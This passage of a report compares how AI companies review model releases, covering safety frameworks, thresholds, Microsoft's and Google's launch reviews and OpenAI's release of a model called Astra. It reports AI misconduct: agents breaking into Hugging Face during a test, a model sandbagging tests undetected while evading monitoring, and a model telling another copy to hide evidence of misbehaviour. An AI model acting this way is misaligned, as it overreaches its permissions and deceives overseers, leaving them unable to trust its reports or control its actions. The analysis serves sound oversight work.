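OpenAI handles marginal risk differently from Anthropic. If OpenAI can confirm that another company has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. OpenAI's framework doesn't include a special board vote.

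For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results for each category of danger and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model passes a threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this. Employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't promise to show it to the public, so outsiders may not learn if the leadership overrules the group.

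The group's standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, is also loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it objects that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be in its safeguards, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

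A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. For more detail on who decides, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May.

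### How OpenAI reviewed Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company placed at Critical, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. Under the framework, OpenAI halts further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

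On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted the next day, announced that the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test that did not involve Astra. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk, so a review can miss a model whose risk OpenAI underestimates.

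On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and gave some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

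OpenAI makes its case for release in the same post. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets around a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, and at first limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

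It is hard to judge whether OpenAI kept its own rule. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then, and *Path to Astra* does say that they must prevent attacks by people using the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. But OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning without publishing the updated framework it had expected to have in place.

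Readers also can't trace the decision through the official steps. The August warning and *Path to Astra* both use "we" throughout for OpenAI. Neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group, names the person who accepted the remaining risk, or discloses whether the board's committee examined the decision.

The disclosures on release day gave more information about the model than about the people who approved it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) includes unwelcome findings, such as that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new requirement for internal deployment. A new Astra model must pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as intended, and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI makes it widely available to staff as a coding agent. Monitoring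 software alerts people who can stop a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines the company's later extension of this approach into a general scheme, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that the company has also invited four outside organisations to assess its models and monitoring from within the company.

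### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might resist human control.

Google tests its models regularly and sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that it gets a warning before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. Google responded by testing for hacking ability more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

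If a model reaches a critical level, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The company makes the model generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. Version 3 extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

On paper, then, the governance body can stop a launch, which gives it a stronger role than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. But Google DeepMind doesn't identify the body. In the February 2025 version of the framework, it gave three examples of bodies that might approve its response to an alert: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It didn't say which of them would make the final decision, or whether the head of Google DeepMind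 or Google could override them. The framework gives no role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Google publishes model cards and, for some models, a separate report on the tests it runs under its framework. If a model reaches a critical level and still poses a serious risk to the public despite safeguards, the company aims to inform the relevant authorities. Google reviews individual products separately.

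### Meta and xAI

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta linked each level of risk to an action. If a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe through hacking or chemical or biological weapons, and safeguards couldn't prevent it, Meta would stop development. It would not release a high-risk model unless it could reduce the risk to moderate. Specialists from several fields would review the remaining risk, and a "leadership team", whose members Meta did not identify, would approve the model, ask for more tests or require changes.

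xAI came closest to a mechanical rule. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it set numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and lie less than half the time on a benchmark for honesty. A numerical limit leaves executives less room to talk themselves into a release, but only for dangers that the benchmark captures. xAI also promised to make particular people responsible for particular risks, without stating who approves a release. It revises its framework often, so these conditions may have changed.

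### Why executives have the last word

The companies' best argument for leaving the decision to executives is that test results don't settle whether to release a model. OpenAI explains that some tests can show a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove it has crossed one. Somebody has to weigh incomplete evidence, sometimes quickly. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent risks, and the company published its first warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. Executives also control the money and staff that safeguards need, so advisers who blocked a release couldn't build the missing safeguards themselves. OpenAI makes the same leader responsible for approving releases and funding safeguards.

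The objection to letting executives decide is that they have a stake in the outcome, since a delay costs their company revenue and may let a rival get ahead. Anthropic requires the outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Its chief executive, who makes the release decision, could not meet that standard. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine whether companies' safety arguments are adequate, but for now it leaves the decision with its executives.

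The Astra case shows that executives will sometimes accept a delay of several weeks, but it is poor evidence that they would accept a year-long one. This doubt is strongest at OpenAI, where the person who makes the decision also appoints the advisers and can ignore their advice. Anthropic's executives at least have to send their staff's criticisms to the board and the trust.

The table below compares the steps, using the 2025 frameworks for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. "Not stated" can mean that a company has no such step or has one it hasn't disclosed. For example, Alphabet's directors may discuss every major Gemini release, and the documents companies send to European regulators may name people whom the public versions leave out.

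| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A date every 3–6 months; sooner for a significantly more capable or riskier model | A deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold | Regular testing; an alert threshold | Development of a frontier model | Deployment of a model |
| Which tests | Capability and behaviour tests, not fixed in advance | Automated tests, then deeper studies on request | Early-warning tests | Tests for specified catastrophic outcomes | Benchmarks with numerical limits |
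| Who writes the report | In-house specialists | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who advises | Colleagues, and usually outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and external experts as needed | Specialists from several fields | Not stated |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | An unnamed governance body | An unnamed leadership team | Not stated |
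| Who can overrule | Not stated for ordinary releases; board and trust must approve if marginal risk is central | The board | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the board sees | The risk report, the decision and internal criticisms | Processes, and any reports it requires | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the public sees | Redacted risk report; system card | Test results, reasons for release and, above a threshold, safeguards | Model card; separate safety report for some models | Model cards and research papers | Benchmark results, if xAI chooses |

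## How Microsoft and Google review many products at once

Anthropic and OpenAI release fairly few major models each year, so senior people can read a report on each one. Microsoft and Google also put AI into search engines, browsers, office software and health services, and many of their launches are minor. Adding a language to a writing assistant, for example, needs less scrutiny than a tool for doctors. Large companies therefore sort launches by risk first and save their specialists' time for the risky ones.

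This makes the sorting as important as the reviews, because a team that misjudges its own product at the start can release it to customers before any specialist has looked at it closely. Microsoft describes its process in its yearly *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), and Google describes its own in its yearly *Progress Report* (2026).

### How Microsoft sorts its launches

Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI, the Responsible AI Standard, sets some requirements for every product and others for particular cases, such as chatbots that hold personal conversations. An employee preparing a launch answers "a small set of fact-based questions", and software assigns the requirements that fit the answers. Microsoft says it has added quality checks, but it doesn't publish the questions or how often the checks find a mistake.

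An earlier set of questions gives some idea of how this works. When the EU banned certain uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, Microsoft asked its engineering teams questions to find out whether a product might fall under the ban. Experts read the answers and followed up on anything unclear. The questions remain in the software that teams use for new products, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

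Teams that want to release generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, also go over their plans with in-house experts, who can add requirements. A product gets a more demanding "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first;
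- cause significant physical or psychological injury, for example through a faulty safety alert in a factory;
- restrict people's human rights, for example through cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling.

Because misuse counts, a team can't avoid the review just by saying that it intends the product for something harmless.

The Office of Responsible AI runs these reviews. Its reviewers include engineers, lawyers and social scientists, and they can consult a panel of other experts within the company. The reviewers set requirements that often go beyond the usual ones. Microsoft gives the example of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. To meet the requirements, the product team left the tool off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record.

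The three criteria don't fully explain which products get a Sensitive Use review. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for office workers, qualified because of its "agentic capabilities", but none of the criteria mentions agents. Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, a web page about its AI programme, lists another case, a feature that lets Microsoft 365 Copilot remember things about its users. Microsoft may be reviewing more products than its criteria require, which would be to its credit, but readers can't use the criteria to work out which products it reviewed this way.

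The Responsible AI Council sits above the office and meets every quarter under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are vice presidents from across the business, each accountable for whether their group follows the rules. The programme's leaders also report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Microsoft describes both bodies as overseeing the programme and gives neither a role in approving individual launches. It prohibits a list of restricted uses. For everything else, it doesn't say who can refuse a launch or who settles disagreements between a product team and its reviewers.

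### How Google divides the work

Google reviews models separately from the products built on them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models such as Gemini. Applications, such as a new Gemini feature in the Chrome browser, go through what Google calls "launch infrastructure", central risk reviews by experts, and several other forums for particular applications.

Google covers all of these bodies in one paragraph of a 16-page report. It doesn't explain what the launch infrastructure is, though this is probably software that tracks each launch and the approvals it needs, perhaps with a questionnaire like Microsoft's. Google also doesn't explain how it decides which applications need a closer look from experts.

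The Launch Review forum may be the unnamed "governance body" in Google DeepMind's safety framework. Google doesn't say who sits on the forum or whether executives can overrule it.

Some of Alphabet's directors sit with senior Google managers on another body, the AGI Futures Council. It advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. Its topics include security priorities and international standards. Google does not describe any role for directors in deciding whether to release a particular model.

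Google's examples mostly describe safeguards. For the Chrome feature that carries out tasks on websites, Google added a second AI model that can veto actions the user wouldn't want, and it made the feature ask before paying for anything. The report leaves out which forum reviewed the feature and whether the reviewers had asked for either safeguard. Much of the rest of the report covers benefits of AI, such as flood warnings and screening for eye disease. In Google's announcement of the report, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026) argue that responsibility also means giving people broad access to these tools. That is a reasonable view, but the pages on benefits contain little about how Google reviews its products.

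### How Microsoft reviewed an image generator

Microsoft gives more detail about some of its reviews. One case study follows two text-to-image models, MAI-Image-1 from autumn 2025 and MAI-Image-2 from spring 2026.

The developers first identified the main risks, which were explicit violence, nudity and harm involving children. They filtered such material out of the training data, so that the models would be less likely to learn to depict it. Then they tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps:

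1. They tried the model with no safety filters, using jailbreaks among other prompts. It produced some harmful images, as nearly all image generators do without filters.
2. They switched on filters that check both the user's request and the finished picture.
3. They ran the filtered model on Microsoft's own collection of hostile prompts. A few results needed a closer look, so they added more detectors.
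4. They tested the improved filters on a public benchmark. The filters blocked more images, and the developers judged the remaining cases highly ambiguous.
5. They examined child safety separately, and found that the model might include children when nobody had asked for them, for instance in a picture of people on a trampoline. They made the filters stricter, although this also blocked some harmless pictures.

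For MAI-Image-2, the developers kept the same basic filters, and people reviewed more than 2,000 of its images. They found very few that might be harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, and rated the risk as low. Before offering the model on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for software developers, the team ran central tests and tightened the filters on images of children again. In Bing Image Creator, it added automated checks on requests and finished pictures. Assessment teams reviewed the results at each release checkpoint, and Microsoft kept monitoring the models after release.

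The stricter child-safety filter is the best evidence in the case study that testing changed the product, since Microsoft accepted a worse experience for some users. But Microsoft doesn't say which changes the developers chose to make and which the reviewers required, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewers caught anything the developers had missed.

Microsoft also gives almost no numbers. It describes the filters' early performance as "strong" but does not give a failure rate or say what rate it would have accepted. The 2,000 images are weaker evidence than they may seem. Even if none of them had been seriously harmful, the true rate could still be about 1 in 670, because a run of 2,000 harmless images would happen about 5% of the time at that rate. A service producing a million images would then make about 1,500 harmful ones, assuming users asked for the same kinds of pictures as the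 testers.

A year earlier, Microsoft had been more precise about Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that can process speech. In tests, the model guessed at sensitive traits from a person's voice, such as where they came from, for 27% of prompts. An instruction not to guess cut this to 0.4%. Because Microsoft reported both rates, readers can see how much the instruction helped and how often the model still guessed.

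### Four counts that don't compare

Microsoft and Google both publish totals that suggest they do a lot of reviewing. Some of the totals are for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a product misbehave. To compare the totals, a reader would need to know what each company counted as one unit, how many products it could have reviewed, and what the reviews led to.

| Count | Period | What is one unit? | Out of how many? | With what result? |
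|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | A case, which can be a product, a feature or a project for one customer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft: nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | Varies within the report | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft: more than 100 red-team "operations" | 2025 | Not defined | Not stated | Not stated |
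| Google: over 350 red-team "exercises" | 2025 | Not defined | Not stated | Not stated |

Microsoft describes the 2,500 as "product and feature reviews" in its key takeaways, as releases it "assessed" in a summary of the year's progress, and as cases that teams "submitted to receive guidance from experts" in the detailed account. These could be quite different totals, because a team might submit a case and then abandon the project, or one product might go through several releases in a year. A team that has received guidance also hasn't necessarily received approval.

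It is also unclear whether the 2,500 releases include all 450 Sensitive Use cases. If they do, about 18% of the releases got the more demanding review. But Sensitive Use reviews also cover AI that isn't generative, so some of the 450 probably fall outside the larger total. Microsoft writes in one place that 30% of the 2,500 releases (about 750) involved agents, and in another that over 30% of the Sensitive Use cases (about 135) did. Both statements may be true.

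Microsoft doesn't give the size of its review team, which makes the workload hard to judge. Nearly 2,500 cases a year is about ten per working day, which a hundred specialists could handle comfortably but five might find impossible.

The red-team totals for 2025 don't show which company did more testing, because a Microsoft operation and a Google exercise may take different amounts of work. Google's total is more than three times as large, but if a typical Microsoft operation took as much work as ten Google exercises, Microsoft would have done nearly three times as much testing. Each total also covers only part of the company's red teaming. Google's is for its Content Adversarial Red Team, which relies on human testers, and Google runs automated attacks as well. Microsoft's is for its central AI Red Team, while product teams do some red teaming of their own.

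Comparing Microsoft's own figures across years works somewhat better. Its red team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and about one and a half times as many in 2025. Microsoft said the 2024 operations included every Phi model it released and every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI service. This is more useful than the total because it means no model in those groups went untested. The 2026 report has no similar statement about red teaming in 2025.

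Microsoft counted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, so the count has nearly doubled. But Microsoft changed its reporting year between the two counts, so neither total includes the first half of 2025. It also changed its rules for sorting launches by risk. The rise could reflect more launches, wider review coverage, or new rules about which launches need a review.

### What happened to the launches

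Neither company reports how many launches its reviewers refused, delayed or changed. Microsoft's case studies describe changes to individual products, such as the filters on its image generators, and some describe a release to a small group before a wider one. But all the case studies are about products that went ahead. The restricted uses show that Microsoft has grounds for refusing a product, but not whether it refused any that year. Google doesn't report how many launches its forums reviewed.

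Microsoft does publish outcomes for problems that people report to its security team. In 2025 the team received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft breaks these cases down by type. For example, 28% turned out not to be vulnerabilities, and 21.3% involved information disclosure. It warns that the data are "inherently noisy" and show only general patterns. It could publish a similar breakdown of its launch reviews, with the same warning.

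### Are the totals worth publishing?

Even rough totals have some value. They show that a company uses its review process regularly, and a sudden fall would give outsiders a reason to ask questions. An auditor with access to the company's records could also check them. Breakdowns can be more informative. Nearly 30% of Microsoft's Sensitive Use cases were custom projects for customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences, which shows that much of the sensitive work happens outside its best-known products.

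But a large total doesn't show that the reviews were good. Microsoft could raise its total by sending more harmless features to review, which might leave its experts less time for the dangerous ones. Companies will have a reason to do this if they start competing on volume.

The number of refusals would be more revealing, but it would also be hard to interpret. A company with few refusals might have lenient reviewers, or it might have teams that ask for advice early and drop their worst ideas before reviewers refuse them. Managers might also press reviewers to record refusals as "withdrawals" if the number were published. A few detailed accounts of launches that reviewers stopped, with product names removed if necessary, would be harder to manipulate and would show what reviewers consider unacceptable.

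## How the same safety terms differ between companies

Microsoft and Google report how many reviews they count without defining what qualifies as a review. Safety frameworks define more of their terms, but each company writes its own definitions, and two companies can use the same word for very different levels of danger.

In its December 2025 survey, METR sorted the contents of twelve frameworks under nine headings. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and how the company will revise the document. Eleven cover protecting model weights, and nine cover when the company will run its tests. The other four headings are capability thresholds, elicitation, conditions for halting a release, and conditions for halting development. Each of these is missing from at least three frameworks.

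Policies under the same heading can differ greatly. For example, METR credits both Google DeepMind and xAI with capability thresholds. Google DeepMind applies a fixed process to any model that reaches one, while xAI says it "may utilize" the thresholds it lists.

### The level of danger that triggers action

Help with biological weapons is one of the dangers that frameworks cover most often, so it is useful for comparing their wording. The table shows the threshold in each framework that most closely matches helping an amateur with a known weapon. Meta's and Microsoft's wording dates from February 2025, and Meta has since published a fuller framework.

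| Company | Name of the threshold | Whom the model helps | With what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| OpenAI | High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
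| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1, a "critical capability level" | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Moderate, high or critical, depending on how much the model helps | "Low and moderate skill actors" | Known "medium-impact" weapons | What would happen without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | High | A "medium-skilled" actor, such as someone with a science education | Known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats | Other available tools and information |

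Someone with a science degree can count as a novice under OpenAI's definition and as medium-skilled under Microsoft's. Google DeepMind classifies attackers by resources instead of skill, so its threshold includes a scientist with a doctorate and no money, who isn't a novice by OpenAI's definition.

Companies use the word "critical" even less consistently. Microsoft rates a model Critical if the model makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI would probably rate that model only High, because it reserves Critical for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Google DeepMind calls all its main thresholds "critical".

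How much a model seems to improve also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a new model with the tools of 2021, so years of small improvements add up. If a company compares each model with whatever else is available at the time, every improvement can look small.

No company in the table specifies how many people the model must help, or how often they must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

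Anthropic and OpenAI both use numbers to define their thresholds for automating AI research, but the numbers differ. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's Critical level requires a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If automation tripled the speed of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical.

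This gap is larger than it sounds because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency with which it is used both triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 9², or 81 times. At five times the speed, it would be 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. The comparison is only rough because the companies use different baseline periods.

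### "Severe" and "catastrophic" harm

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its first framework referred to "catastrophic risks" instead (OpenAI, 2023).

Anthropic still refers to catastrophic risk, a term it uses "in its plain meaning". Its examples are threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves legal definitions to its compliance documents. For new kinds of biological weapons, it gives the more concrete standard of events at least as bad as COVID-19.

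Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) distinguishes "severe" harm from a lower level, "significant" harm, but gives no number of deaths or amount of damage for either.

An attack that killed 3,000 people would therefore count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition but fall well short of Anthropic's examples of catastrophe. Readers can't tell how Google DeepMind would classify it. If OpenAI reported a low risk of severe harm and Anthropic a low risk of catastrophe, OpenAI would be making the broader claim. Both companies have other policies for lesser harms.

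### Which dangers count at all

The frameworks also leave out different dangers. This table shows which ones can trigger action under each company's framework.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under study | Yes | No |
| Hacking | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
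| Large-scale manipulation | No | No | Yes, as an "exploratory" threshold | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models that undermine human control | Yes | Under study | Yes, at a lower level of harm | No |

A company may study a danger without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI studies several model abilities that could weaken its safeguards, such as deliberately underperforming in tests, and may require stronger safeguards if it finds them. But it sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A serious danger that nobody knows how to measure would therefore not get a threshold.

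OpenAI's documents differ on whether they cover manipulation. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" and for loss of control.

Meta's column may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with provisions on loss of control, which METR didn't list among the dangers in the 2025 text.

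### What "deployment" includes

When companies promise to test a model "before deployment," they often mean before anyone outside the company uses it, so their own employees may use it before it is tested.

Google DeepMind defines "deployment" most clearly. External deployment is release to anyone outside Google, and internal deployment is release to Google's employees. The company promises to check a new model against its thresholds before the first external deployment, but employees may already be using the model by then. If the model could help people make weapons, Google DeepMind must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it externally, but not before using it internally. The company argues that background checks and access restrictions address the risk of employees misusing the model. For models that can speed up AI research or evade oversight, it also requires approval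 before "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security systems.

OpenAI's requirements depend on the type and level of a model's dangerous abilities. For a model with High biological ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For one with High hacking ability, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but it doesn't define "large-scale". At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development.

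The timing matters because employees often give models access to valuable code and computers. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI in 2026 to evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after". OpenAI's monitoring of internal deployments had already found incidents before METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In some, a model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An outside test done before public release can therefore still come after employees have encountered the problem. METR added that such a test can't establish whether later models behave better or have become better at evading monitoring.

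OpenAI can reasonably reply that internal use is a way to find problems. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This incident supports a small internal trial, but it is also a reason not to give a new model to the whole company at once.

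Some dangerous activity doesn't count as either internal or external deployment. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now monitors all tests and reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) that involve tools.

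### "Sufficient" safeguards and "acceptable" risk

OpenAI releases a model it rates High in capability only if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It promised "stronger requirements" for what that means in practice when it introduced the current framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff must decide how well each safeguard has to work, but OpenAI doesn't publish the required levels in the framework.

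The Astra release shows why it is hard for outsiders to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, 8.5% of the requests designed to trick Astra into helping with hacking got past its refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past them, a person who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of doing so at least once. OpenAI also has filters that can block a reply and monitoring that can catch repeated attempts, so the true risk could be much lower. Without a required level of protection for the whole system, outsiders can't tell how OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient.

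Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known biological weapons at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which include filters, controls on who gets exemptions from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security for model weights. It recommends a more demanding test for the industry as a whole, under which a company should make a "strong argument" that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that test too but doesn't guarantee it.

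To decide what is "acceptable", Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what rivals' models can do, and how often people have tried similar misuse. It acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic promises to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Under either approach, the company could accept more remaining risk from a very useful model than from a less useful one. OpenAI's wording concerns only the size of the risk, but the company could easily consider benefits when judging what is "sufficient" without saying so.

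### One model under four frameworks

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model to the public, but its tests show that some biology graduates who would have failed alone can make a known biological threat with the model's help.

| Framework | Likely classification | What the company would then have to do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Over the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain at least ASL-3 protections and describe them in its risk reports | Whether the help is significant, and whether the threat has enough potential for catastrophe |
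| OpenAI, version 2 | High | Secure the model during development, and have sufficient safeguards against misuse before external release | How many novices must succeed |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Over the critical level if the added harm is severe; otherwise possibly over a lower "tracked" level | Find the remaining risk acceptable before external release; at the critical level, also write a safety case | Where significant harm becomes severe |
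| Meta, February 2025 | Moderate or high; critical only if the model "uniquely" enables the attack | If high, reduce the risk to moderate before release; if critical and impossible to fix, stop development | How much help separates the levels, and how Meta would show that its model was essential |

Under all four frameworks, the company could release this model if its safeguards were good enough. Only Meta's framework might require abandoning it, and only if Meta could show that the attack depended on the model.

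The answers change if the weapon could kill hundreds of people but not thousands. The model would probably still be rated High at OpenAI, because that threshold covers known threats and sets no minimum death toll. It might cross only Google DeepMind's lower level, and it might not cross Anthropic's threshold at all. The threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not itself require the weapon to be potentially catastrophic, so the argument that the same model crossed it would have been stronger in 2025.

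If only employees used a model, OpenAI would need to secure it but wouldn't need safeguards against misuse, and Google DeepMind wouldn't need to formally judge the remaining misuse risk.

### When a rival's safeguards affect the answer

Suppose another company already sells a model that gives the same help with weaker safeguards. Meta's model would no longer "uniquely" enable the attack, so it would be hard to classify as critical. Google DeepMind could count the rival's model as evidence that its own model adds little risk. OpenAI could lower its requirements if it announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of what other companies do.

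When a company judges a model's marginal risk against competitors, the model's classification or the safeguards it needs can change because of what a competitor did, even if the model itself has not changed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the frameworks of at least six companies explicitly or implicitly allowed for this comparison, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The paper considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and a company might instead compare a new model with its previous one or with a world without AI. But it raises concerns about using competitors as the baseline, noting that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

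The companies argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. Whether this is right depends on how many attackers would switch models. Suppose five companies each face 1,000 misuse attempts and stop 99% of them, so that 50 attempts succeed in total. If one company weakens its safeguards and stops only 90%, and no attackers switch, the total rises to 140. If the other four then weaken theirs and stop 91%, still more than the first company, the total rises to 460.

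But if all the attackers move to the weakest model, 500 attempts succeed whatever the other four companies do, and those companies are right that their stricter safeguards prevent nothing. Determined terrorists might well seek out the weakest model. Ordinary users who get dangerous health advice don't choose a chatbot for its weak safeguards, so Williams and colleagues expect such harm to grow with the number of people using poorly protected models. They also point out that an attacker might combine two models with different strengths and do more damage than with either alone.

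To make the comparison, a company must also work out whether its rival's model is as dangerous as its own, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own would add to the total risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them, and assessing a rival's model from public documents is harder than assessing one's own. Incomplete or incomparable results may therefore mislead other companies as well as the public, and a mistaken comparison could lead a company to remove useful safeguards.

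Williams and colleagues warn that standards could fall suddenly, if several companies react to one careless rival, or so gradually that nobody notices. If each release were 10% riskier than the last, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6, though each increase would look small. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would keep it from having the weakest standards, but it could still lower them as the rival's fall.

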